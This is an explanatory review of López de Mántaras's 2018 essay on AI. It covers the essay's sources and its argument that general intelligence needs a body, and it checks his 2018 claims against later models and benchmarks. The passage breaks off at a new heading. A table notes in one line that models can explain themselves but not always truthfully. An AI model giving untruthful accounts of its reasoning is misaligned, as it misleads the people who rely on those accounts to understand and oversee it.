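# Ramon López de Mántaras's essay "The Future of AI: Toward Truly Intelligent Artificial Intelligences"

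## What is the essay, and how does it tell the history of AI?

"The Future of AI: Toward Truly Intelligent Artificial Intelligences" is an essay on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) that the Spanish computer scientist Ramon López de Mántaras wrote for general readers in 2018. In his view, every existing system was good at one narrow thing. To become as broadly intelligent as people, he thought, machines would need bodies and the common sense that comes from acting in the world. López de Mántaras founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. Barcelona City Council's *Portrait of Ramon López de Mántaras* lists him as an emeritus research professor there. His research covers case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one), machine learning and AI for music.

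The essay is on pages 160 to 174 of *¿Hacia una nueva Ilustración?*, the eleventh in a series of yearly books that the Spanish bank BBVA gives away through OpenMind, its online project for popularising research. Twenty-three specialists contributed to the book, on subjects from cosmology to cybersecurity. The essay's English translation is also online as BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of AI*.

Citations usually date the essay to 2018, which is the right year for the text, although the printed English translation dates from 2019. The book's Spanish edition has a 2018 copyright line covering the edition, texts and translations, its suggested citation gives 2018, and its prologue gives OpenMind's 2018 visitor numbers as a forecast. A post of 27 February, BBVA OpenMind's *Towards a New Enlightenment?* (2019), offered the "new book" for download, and a bookseller's record, Elkar's *Towards a New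 Enlightenment?* (2019), dates the English paperback to 2019. BBVA presented the book in Madrid in May 2019, with López de Mántaras among the speakers, according to BBVA's *Carlos Torres Vila* (2019).

### An essay built from two earlier texts

Much of the essay repeats, often sentence for sentence, two earlier works by López de Mántaras. *Passat, present i futur de la intel·ligència artificial* (2018) is the inaugural speech he read to the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy, on 19 February 2018. *Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an article in the University of Valencia's journal *Mètode*, which received it in December 2017 and accepted it in July 2018. The speech is probably as old as the article, since a layout stamp in the printed booklet is dated 19 December 2017.

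| Passage | Speech | *Mètode* | OpenMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's early neural networks and his test | yes | no | no |
| No general intelligence without a body | yes | no | yes |
| Loss of privacy | yes | no | yes |
| Case against autonomous weapons | yes | no | yes |
| Learning cause and effect | no | no | yes |
| Catastrophic forgetting | no | no | yes |
| Research expected to matter most | data-driven AI | data-driven AI | hybrid systems |

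The pages on privacy and weapons in the OpenMind version are absent from *Mètode*, but the speech has them in nearly the same words. López de Mántaras went further in the speech and wanted to ban programs that trade shares in fractions of a second, an example he later dropped. On this subject, the OpenMind version adds only the claim that the true dangers of AI are "already here" and that superintelligence is not among them.

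Nearly all the technical additions concern the weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. For OpenMind, López de Mántaras wrote new passages on telling causes from effects and on catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of an old skill when it learns a new one. He also added how much data and energy these systems need, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". In *Mètode*, he expected the most important research to keep depending on "massive data-driven AI", with extra modules to explain its results. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he instead gives first place to hybrids that combine deep learning with systems that can reason from stored knowledge. He seems to have become less optimistic about learning from data alone during 2018, though *Mètode* accepted the article with the old forecast as late as July.

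López de Mántaras probably didn't doubt the point about embodiment (having a body that senses and acts on its surroundings) that is missing from *Mètode*. The article reports the case for embodiment as a strong criticism of other approaches, but leaves out his flat statement that general intelligence cannot exist without it. However, the Catalan abstract of what looks like the same article, *Progressos, reptes i riscos de la Intel·ligència Artificial*, calls embodiment a key to general AI, almost exactly as the OpenMind abstract does. Someone may have cut the point for length.

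The English version also contains two errors. It dates a speech by Gabriel García Márquez to 1936, when he was a child; he gave it in 1986, and the Spanish text has no date. More seriously, it describes artificial neurons as models that "closely resemble" the electrical activity of real ones. The Spanish BBVA OpenMind edition has "modelos muy aproximados", which *Mètode* translates as "very approximate models". López de Mántaras must have meant that the models are rough, since he goes on to list how they differ from real neurons.

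### The physical symbol system hypothesis

López de Mántaras begins his account of AI with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American founders of the field. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, they proposed that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

A physical symbol system holds symbols, combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, store, compare and change those structures. For example, a program with the symbols A, B, TABLE and ON can form ON(A, TABLE), meaning that block A is on the table. When block A is moved onto block B, a process can replace that structure with ON(A, B). The symbols are physical because something must carry them, such as circuits in a computer or networks of neurons in a person, and on this hypothesis it doesn't matter which. If such a system is *necessary* for general intelligence,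 people must be physical symbol systems too. If it is *sufficient*, the right program could make a computer generally intelligent.

López de Mántaras treats this as a scientific hypothesis that nobody should accept or reject in advance, and AI as the field that tests it by trying to build a generally intelligent machine. This is faithful to Newell and Simon, who called their lecture "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry". One generally intelligent program would show that symbols can be enough, but no number of failures would rule that out, because the next program might succeed. The claim that symbols are necessary is even harder to refute. A generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would refute it, but López de Mántaras counts neural networks and evolutionary programs as compatible with the hypothesis, so it is hard to say what sort of computer program could ever do so.

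López de Mántaras summarizes Newell and Simon accurately but omits their requirement that symbols *designate* objects, describing only how symbols are combined and transformed. A structure designates an object if, by using the structure, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. This omission matters because he later objects that abstract descriptions mean nothing to a machine without a body, and designation was Newell and Simon's answer to that worry. He could have argued that their answer fails, but the essay doesn't mention it.

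### Weak and strong, specific and general

The hypothesis concerns *general* intelligence, so López de Mántaras separates specific AI, which behaves intelligently in one narrow domain such as chess, from general AI, which does so across domains as people do. (His Spanish and Catalan quotations of the hypothesis omit the word "general", though he then insists on it.) He combines this with a distinction that the American philosopher John Searle drew in 1980. Strong AI is the view that a properly programmed computer is a mind, not merely a simulation of one. Weak AI, as López de Mántaras uses the term, covers programs that perform tasks or model aspects of thought without having mental states.

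| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** (no mental states) | All AI up to 2018, in his judgement | Possible: a human range of abilities with nothing experienced |
| **Strong** (a mind) | Empty, in his view | A machine with a mind and human-like breadth |

General AI need not be strong (the top right cell), because a machine might do everything a person can do and still have no inner life. The bottom left cell, for AI that is strong but not general, is empty because López de Mántaras supposes that any real mind must match human intelligence.

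That last step is doubtful, and it isn't Searle's. A mind can be narrow, since a frog's mind, if it has one, does few things. Searle's own main example was a set of programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories, such as a man's visit to a restaurant. Enthusiasts said these programs literally understood the stories, which was a strong AI claim about a very specific system. Searle thought the claim was false, but not because the programs were narrow.

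López de Mántaras reports that Searle tried to prove strong AI impossible, but he leaves out the argument, a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the shapes of the characters with other shapes, which he copies out and passes back. The rules are so good that readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

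The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still understand nothing. Defenders say this assumes its conclusion, since the memorised program might support an understanding that the man has no access to. Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols connect with things. Searle rejected that too, because the man would receive the camera's output as more meaningless shapes. Searle's objection is awkward for the essay, which cites him against strong AI but also looks to a body to give symbols their meaning.

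The essay also distorts Searle's views in two smaller ways. Searle used "weak AI" to mean the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, for instance to state and test psychological hypotheses precisely. López de Mántaras mentions this meaning, but only after crediting Searle with a looser one that engineers adopted later, programs for specific tasks. The BBVA OpenMind version also has a properly *designed* computer where the speech and the *Mètode* article have a properly *programmed* one. This change matters because Searle denied only that a program could supply the causal powers needed for thought. He held that brains are machines that think, and that an artefact with the same causal powers might think too.

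### Four models of AI

López de Mántaras sorts the field into four models and asks of each whether the system has a body and acts in real surroundings.

**Symbolic AI** applies the Newell–Simon hypothesis most directly. Programmers describe a piece of the world in a language based on mathematical logic, and the program reasons over that description from the top down. It uses logical inference and heuristic search, which applies rules of thumb to try the most promising possibilities first. A chess program of this kind lists the legal moves and the replies to each, scores the resulting positions and explores the better ones further. It doesn't need to see the board or physically move the pieces. López de Mántaras thinks early programs succeeded at chess and simple theorems because these tasks required no contact with the world. The pioneers also lacked languages that could represent a real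 environment efficiently. He doesn't dismiss the approach, and notes that robots now use it for learning and making decisions.

**Connectionist AI** works from the bottom up, on the hypothesis that intelligence emerges from many simple connected units. López de Mántaras traces it to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a logical unit. As López de Mántaras describes it, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

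A unit with two inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 1.5 computes "and". If both inputs are 1, the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the output is 1. If only one input is 1, the sum is 1 and the output is 0. If both weights are raised to 2, a single active input is enough to exceed the threshold, and the same unit computes "or". Feeding the outputs of such units into other units makes a network, which learns by adjusting its weights until it gives the wanted answers. McCulloch and Pitts's neurons could not learn this way because their connections were fixed. In their model, one active inhibitory input also kept a neuron from firing. Adjustable weights came later, notably with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s, but the essay treats the two steps as one.

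Like symbolic programs, these networks need no body, and López de Mántaras thinks they have the same limits. He also argues that they leave out much of the brain's biology. Real neurons have branching dendrites with chemical as well as electrical properties, and receive tens of thousands of connections. Most brain cells, he writes, are glial cells, which regulate neurons and signal to one another, and no connectionist model includes them. He therefore considers the models very incomplete "at best" and erroneous at worst. (The "at worst" is new in OpenMind.) He uses the same complexity to argue against predictions of a superintelligence copied from the brain.

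López de Mántaras's complaint about missing glia relied on an outdated figure. In the speech and in *Mètode* he put glia at 90% of brain cells, which he softened to "most" in OpenMind. But in 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had counted about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, roughly one to one. More seriously, leaving out glia makes a network a worse model of the brain, but it counts against the network as a route to intelligence only if intelligence has to be made the brain's way. López de Mántaras himself allows that programs can perform mental functions by processes "totally unlike" the brain's.

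**Evolutionary computation** also borrows from biology. From the early 1960s, some researchers tried to evolve programs instead of writing them, and the essay cites John Holland's 1975 book for the method. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, each coded as a string, or "chromosome". The computer scores them, keeps the better ones, and makes new ones by crossing and mutation. Crossing 110010 with 001111 at the midpoint gives 110111, and a mutation might flip one digit. Scores tend to rise over many generations. Since AI is in a sense a search for programs that behave intelligently, researchers hoped evolution might find them. López de Mántaras reports excellent results on optimisation problems and "many limitations" elsewhere, without naming any. One limitation is that a random change to a working program usually breaks it, so the search gets little guidance.

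**Embodied AI** is López de Mántaras's answer to what the other three approaches lack. An agent with sensors and limbs can connect its symbols to what it perceives, while a program without a body has only a programmer's description. He favours a version that keeps an internal representation of the world, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks at first thought unnecessary.

As a history, the essay leaves out a good deal. The most noticeable omission today is the transformer, the neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in June 2017, in which each word of a text draws on the others according to learned weights. Later large language models were built on it, but in 2018 it was chiefly known as a better way to translate, and a survey for general readers could fairly leave it out. López de Mántaras's brief treatment of the learning methods behind the successes he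 admires is harder to excuse. His account of connectionism goes no further than the adjustment of weights. It omits backpropagation, the procedure popularised in 1986 that works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error, and the 2012 image-recognition results that won the field over to deep learning.

The essay also omits reinforcement learning, or learning by reward and penalty. López de Mántaras had called it one of AI's most successful techniques in the speech, but he cut the pages on Turing where he said so. The omission leaves his account of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016, incomplete. He credits its success to the analysis of huge amounts of data. AlphaGo did learn from records of human games, but it then improved by playing against itself, and it chose its moves by combining neural networks with a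 tree search of the kind he classifies as symbolic AI.

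## Why does the essay say general intelligence needs a body?

In the BBVA OpenMind essay, López de Mántaras goes from the complaint that the other three models of AI lack a body to the flat claim that "without a body general intelligence cannot exist". He doesn't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to have four premises:

1. A machine without a body has only a programmer's descriptions of the world, and its symbols mean nothing to it.
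2. An agent's sensors and motors determine which interactions it can have with its surroundings.
3. Those interactions shape its cognitive abilities. This is the idea of situated cognition.
4. In people these abilities mature in stages, which might guide the design of intelligent machines.

### Where the premises come from

Philosophers call the worry about meaning the symbol grounding problem, after a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad's solution was to tie basic symbols to categories learned through the senses and build the other symbols from those. López de Mántaras doesn't cite Harnad but proposes much the same.

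López de Mántaras takes the idea of a "situated" agent from Rodney Brooks. In "Intelligence without Reason" (1991), Brooks described robots controlled by layers of simple behaviours. In one, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot held a full model of the room. Brooks thought the world was its own best model, since a robot can always look again. López de Mántaras reports, without citing a source, that Brooks later admitted that agents often need an internal representation to decide rationally.

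The philosophical case comes from Hubert Dreyfus. His first attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), argued that programs left out three human ways of processing information: awareness at the fringe of consciousness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. Two years later, he made the case for a body in the article "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". The essay cites Dreyfus (1992) for this argument, but that book is a new edition of a 1972 book that already had a chapter on the body. The essay also traces the idea to Martin Heidegger, but Dreyfus's chapter owes more to Maurice Merleau-Ponty, because Heidegger wrote little about the body.

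The stages come from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In his account, infants up to about two know things only by acting on them, for instance by shaking, dropping or searching for them. Children then begin to think in symbols, and they reason logically about concrete things from about seven and about hypotheses from about eleven. An argument that intelligence needs a body would have to rely on the infant stage, but the book López de Mántaras cites, by Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget, is mainly about the last stage. In one of its experiments, children try to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster, and only the older ones reliably change one thing at a time. In any case, López de Mántaras says only that the stages "may possibly" help designers, which doesn't support the claim that a body is necessary.

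López de Mántaras cites no source for the two remaining premises, about sensors and motors and about interactions shaping the mind. He writes that these ideas led to developmental robotics, research on robots that acquire abilities in stages through their own experience. For this he cites a 2001 article by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. They contrasted their approach with three older ones: programming a machine for a task, "spoon-feeding" edited data to a learning program written for one task, and evolving robots over generations. They wanted a robot with a general learning program that, like an infant, would find out what to learn as it went along.

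### How a developmental robot learns

López de Mántaras could have given an example from his own institute. *Incremental Active Learning of Sensorimotor Models in Developmental Robotics* (Ribes, 2015), a doctoral thesis he co-supervised, describes how a humanoid robot called iCub learned to copy a short tune.

The robot stood at a touch-sensitive table that displayed a grid of virtual keys. When it slid a virtual object across the grid with its finger, each cell played a different note at a different tempo. A person played a sequence of notes, and the robot had to find where those notes were. As it explored, it built a statistical model of the instrument, which linked positions on the table with sounds, and another of its body, which linked its intended movements with where and when its finger arrived. Before each touch, the robot calculated how much touching each of several positions would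 reduce its uncertainty. It then chose one at random, with the more informative positions more likely to be chosen, and updated its models with the result.

The robot needed fewer examples when it chose touches this way than when it explored at random. Ribes tested the instrument model after 20, 80 and 200 examples. The body model helped most with the two hardest movements, because the robot had learned which places it could not reach in time and could aim for another place that played the same note. In another of Ribes's experiments, a wheeled robot predicted changes in its camera image, and its errors fell sharply once the model took the robot's own movements into account.

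A second system shows how a robot can discover its own body. In *From passive to interactive object learning and recognition through self-identification*, an iCub and another humanoid watched a scene and picked out things that might be objects. They then compared what they saw with the signals from their own joints, because anything that moved in step with those signals was probably part of the robot. The robots learned 20 objects and recognised them 88.5% of the time, and their models improved when they handled the objects.

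These results support the modest idea that acting helps a machine learn, but they are far from general intelligence. Ribes's robot learned a few notes on a table that people had designed for it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could apply what it learned to a different kind of task.

### Does the conclusion follow?

López de Mántaras infers from "the body shapes intelligence" that "without a body general intelligence cannot exist", but this doesn't follow. Learning the piano shapes how a composer thinks about music, yet someone who plays no instrument might still compose. If sensors and motors shape the mind, a machine with different ones, or none, should think differently from people. López de Mántaras draws this weaker conclusion himself at the end of the essay, writing that artificial intelligences, "even general ones", will never be the same as human intelligence.

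A defender could reply that interaction is the source of abilities as well as an influence on them, and that an agent that never interacted with anything would have nothing to learn. That seems right, but limbs are only one means of interacting. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again also learns what its actions do. The defender then has to explain what an agent can learn from pushing a block that it can't learn from running code. The natural answer is knowledge of the physical world, on which so much other human knowledge rests. The argument then depends largely on whether machines can learn the same things from text or video.

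The premise about meaning has a different problem, because general AI in the essay's sense requires only the right behaviour. A machine whose symbols mean nothing to it might still count as generally intelligent, even without understanding. The premise would be a better argument against strong AI.

The best reply is that meaning affects behaviour. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports a version of this reply that the philosopher Lisa Miracchi gave at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. She argues that real animals detect flies with many mechanisms, which cover for each other and keep adjusting to the surroundings, so nobody can explain how they work without mentioning the flies. She is answering a thought experiment in which two species of frog have the same neural circuit, which signals flies in one and ants in the other. The circuit alone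 would then seem to explain the frogs' behaviour, and "fly" would be merely our label for it. If Miracchi is right about real animals, a machine cut off from the things its symbols stand for should do worse, especially in unfamiliar situations. Two others at the workshop disagreed. They thought that the physical parts of a brain mean nothing either, and that the challenge for AI is to arrange such parts so that they behave as if meanings mattered.

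Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, doubt that understanding involves anything beyond behaviour such as discussing how houses are built, correcting mistakes about them and applying the idea to new cases. If a chatbot can do all this, they think the sceptic must name some further, observable sign of understanding that it lacks, though they accept that philosophers haven't settled the matter.

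Miracchi's reply successfully defends the premise, but it also turns it into a prediction that machines without bodies will fail to behave intelligently across domains. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, when no machine of any kind behaved that way. But evidence can overturn it, so "cannot exist" was too strong.

### People who sense or move less

At the same workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients temporarily paralysed by drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles stay conscious and can think almost normally. Another participant added that people with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move, have written books by blinking. So people can think while almost completely unable to move. But these people developed their minds with working bodies, which leaves open whether someone could acquire general intelligence without one. People who have lacked a sense or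 much movement from birth are a better test of that.

John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn facts about colour but never understand it. The Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, an account of a later talk by López de Mántaras, cites Locke in support of embodiment. Locke seems to have been largely wrong about colour. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults (20 and 35 people) knew about animals' appearance. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, yet reasoned about colour much as sighted people did. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons.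 The blind participants had missed some facts but understood what colour is for. They had still spent their lives hearing, touching and acting in the world, so the studies show only that people can do without one sense.

Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from early in life, restricts movement instead. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave 96 children and adolescents with the disease a standard test of visual puzzles. Their average IQ was 109.6, compared with 107.3 for 45 healthy siblings and 104.1 for 59 other healthy children. A child can therefore develop normal intelligence with much less movement than usual, though it doesn't follow that a child could do so with none. Infants with the most severe form rarely lived to school age at the time, and the children in the study could see, hear, feel and ask other people to move things for them.

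The best-known evidence on the other side is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to reach out a paw as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens in the baskets did not, although they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light. The kittens needed to move themselves, as well as see, to learn to guide their movements by sight. This strongly supports the premise that interactions shape abilities, but the ability tested was control of the body itself.

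### Machines that watch or read first

Piaget thought that infants learn that hidden objects still exist partly by searching for them, from about eight months. In the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed infants of about five months a screen that seemed to rotate straight through a box hidden behind it. The infants looked longer at this than at a possible event, which suggests that they expected the box to be there before they could search for it. (Some psychologists think that the infants were reacting to something simpler, such as how much the screen moved.)

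In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method to test PLATO, a neural network that learned to predict how objects would move by training only on computer-generated videos. The researchers measured its "surprise" by how wrong its predictions were. Across tests of five ideas, such as that objects persist and that solid things don't pass through each other, its surprise was greater for impossible events than for possible ones. The effect appeared after as little as 28 hours of video. The Bankinter Innovation Foundation's article presents PLATO as support for giving AI a body, but PLATO never acted on anything, so it is better evidence for the opposite view. However, the researchers marked out the objects in the videos for it, and similar networks without separate objects did much worse.

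Later systems needed less help. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. It distinguished possible from impossible events with 98% accuracy on one standard test. But Meta researchers soon published a harder test with more complex scenes. People got almost everything right on it, while most models did little better than guessing. The models had evidently learned some physics from watching videos, but much less than people know.

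Meta's next version, V-JEPA 2, is more relevant to the essay because it controlled a robot. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To move an object, it predicted the results of various movements and chose the one that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories new to it, it picked up an object and put it somewhere else in about 65% to 80% of attempts.

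This reverses the order López de Mántaras proposed, in which a robot gets its common sense from its own experience. Robots that run on language models reverse it even more plainly. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, write a robot's movements in a form the model can produce, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind's RT-2 robot, introduced in 2023, succeeded at 62% of tasks its robot training hadn't covered, against 32% for an earlier robot without the web training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of their training came from mobile robots doing housework.

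Researchers still work on developmental robotics, but they now seem to use it mostly to study development. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) calls the robot iCub the field's de facto standard. iCub has the proportions of a four-year-old and 4,000 pressure sensors in its skin. The project transfers real babies' movements to iCub and to simulated robots to reconstruct what the babies sense.

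A defender of the essay has two good replies. The first is that robots still need practice in the physical world. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who see embodiment as the key to general AI, name the shortage of data as the main bottleneck for robots of this kind. But this shows only that a machine needs a body to become good at *physical* tasks, which nobody disputes. The second reply is that text and videos record what people with bodies did and saw, so the models' common sense comes from us. I think this is true, but it requires only that somebody had a body, whereas the essay claims that the machine itself must have one.

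### What counts as a body?

Researchers were still defending the essay's conclusion in 2026. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop for neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human abilities grew out of those of other animals. But all those agents are also made of living cells, and few people would conclude that a general intelligence must be. Examples of this sort show that embodied general intelligence is possible, and leave open whether any other kind is. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes a related point. Humans are our only instance of general intelligence, so researchers need some way to separate what any general intelligence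 requires from what people merely happen to have. (Bakshi still thinks that symbols need grounding.)

Fellous and colleagues also weaken the claim that general intelligence needs a body. They count simulated agents as embodied, so a simulated animal in a simulated world would qualify. And they suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, while embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. Since the essay defines general AI by behaviour, a convincing enough simulation would meet its definition.

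Pothos and Widdows agree that different bodies produce different kinds of intelligence, but conclude that chatbots are close to general intelligence without much of a body. They don't say chatbots have reached it, partly because chatbots still do worse than people at physical tasks. On this view, a machine needs a body to do certain jobs, but not to be intelligent. Their view seems to have shifted. The abstract of their paper's 2025 preprint listed embodiment among four ingredients essential, together with language, to humanity's greatest achievements, and the published abstract omits the list.

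Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, raise another objection to this idea. They see no reason in principle why moving through space should teach a machine more than other kinds of action do. They argue that a program without a body could also learn causes and effects if it had enough of the right data, though a robot might learn them faster. A defender of the idea can answer that watching often leaves causes unclear. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, and only someone who moves the needle by hand finds out that it doesn't cause the storm. Acting does have this advantage, but a machine can also watch a video of someone else moving the needle.

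Beaulieu and Kriegman think living bodies matter because they build, repair and change themselves, and will die if they fail. A phone loses nothing when its battery runs out, since its owner can recharge it. By this standard, the iCub at its keyboard has a body but isn't embodied, because its designers fixed what it could sense and do. A program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. If so, the essay's developmental robots would be a poor route to the self-maintenance that makes bodies important. But Beaulieu and Kriegman give no evidence that general intelligence depends on a self-maintaining body either.

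## Which limits and forecasts did the essay set out, and how have they fared?

López de Mántaras also listed things that the AI of 2018 could not do. These claims are easier to check than his argument about bodies, because researchers can look for each failure. He was mostly right about the systems of that time, but language models have since overcome several of the limits, often in ways he didn't expect.

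| Claim | In 2018 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program cannot play checkers | True of the strongest programs | False of general models |
| Machines lack common sense | True | Largely false in text, partly true of pictures |
| Deep learning cannot tell cause from effect | Too strong | False as a general rule |
| Networks forget old tasks | True of ordinary training | Less severe with the best methods |
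| Networks cannot explain themselves | Mostly true | They can, but not always truthfully |
| Networks need too much data and energy | True | Still true, on a far larger scale |

### Chess and checkers

López de Mántaras illustrates narrowness with a program that plays chess like a grandmaster but cannot play checkers, a much simpler game. He says that someone has to write a separate program for checkers, whereas a human chess player can learn to play it "perfectly in a matter of minutes". People do learn the rules in minutes, but playing perfectly is much harder. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues began work on checkers in 1989 and did not prove until 2007 that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In *Mètode*, López de Mántaras had written only that chess players can take advantage of what they know.

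A single program had played both games 25 years earlier. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) described METAGAMER, which read the rules of a chess-like game, estimated each piece's value, and used those values to search for good moves. It played new games competitively on its first attempt, though not at grandmaster level.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, is a harder case for the essay because it was far stronger than any grandmaster. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules, without the human games that AlphaGo had started from. Its neural network gave each move a probability and estimated the game's result, and its tree search used both to find better moves. As AlphaZero played against itself, the network learned to predict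 the search's moves and the games' actual results. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none. The same method mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so nobody had to design a new program for each game. But the researchers trained "a separate instance" for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. López de Mántaras was therefore right that skill didn't carry over between games.

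Today one language model can play many games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had general models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game about lying and spotting liars, without special training or tools. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess and among the best at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won. Models still proposed illegal moves, and the weaker ones did so more often as a game went on.

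In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested models on 35 games, including checkers. They gave the models each game's rules in a logical language and asked what position would follow a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every detail right in all the checkers cases and 85% of the chess cases, though models did worse when they had to follow several moves in a row.

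Specialist programs remain much stronger. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a general algorithm that scored at most 7% against Stockfish and about 1% against a specialist checkers program. None of these tests shows whether getting better at chess makes a model better at checkers, a transfer López de Mántaras thought people could make. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?*, use nearly the same example, a Go program that cannot play chess. They conclude that language models require a new way of judging generality, because training on the single abstract goal of predicting the next piece of text produced abilities at an open-ended range of tasks.

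### Common sense

López de Mántaras thought the main thing AI lacked was common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts that adults use without being taught them. He gave three examples: water always flows downward, you drag an object on a string by pulling and not by pushing, and a glass fits in a cupboard but not the other way round. He hoped that developmental robotics would supply such knowledge.

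Machines were bad at common-sense reasoning in 2018. One standard test used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what was too big. Guessing gives 50%. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, and in mid-2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reached 64% with language models. Within about two years, larger language models scored around 90%. Chatbots can now explain all three of the essay's examples and add exceptions, such as water in a pump. They learned this mostly from text, without the lived experience that López de Mántaras thought common sense came from.

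AI models are less reliable than a high score suggests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. It is also a small test of the essay's claim, because only 16 questions concern everyday physics. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

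The essay's claim holds up best for pictures. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about what people infer from a photo or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. When models failed questions about what an object could be used for or whether something was within reach, the main cause was misjudging size and fit.

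Two of the sample questions in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) closely resemble the cupboard and string examples. One asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf with visible gaps, and the other asks whether the chains pulling a plough are bearing its weight. Three leading models got both questions wrong on all three attempts, answering that the shelf was too full and that the taut chains were slack. A model can evidently state a general fact in words and still fail to apply it to a picture.

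The comparison favours people somewhat, because Guo and colleagues kept only the questions on which every reviewer agreed, about 15% of their original set. Models also beat people on some spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests imagined movement, people answered 71.3% of questions about distance thresholds correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly, though the people and the model were given different sets of questions.

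López de Mántaras wrote that perhaps the most important lesson of sixty years of AI is that the problems that seemed hardest, such as playing Go, proved relatively easy for machines, while those that seemed easiest proved hardest. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made this observation famous in 1988. In *Mètode*, López de Mántaras wrote that machines still could not grasp the deep meaning of language or interpret a visual scene, though both tasks look easy. Machines have since progressed much further with language than with scenes, so the lesson is still a good guide to vision but no longer to conversation.

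### Causes and effects

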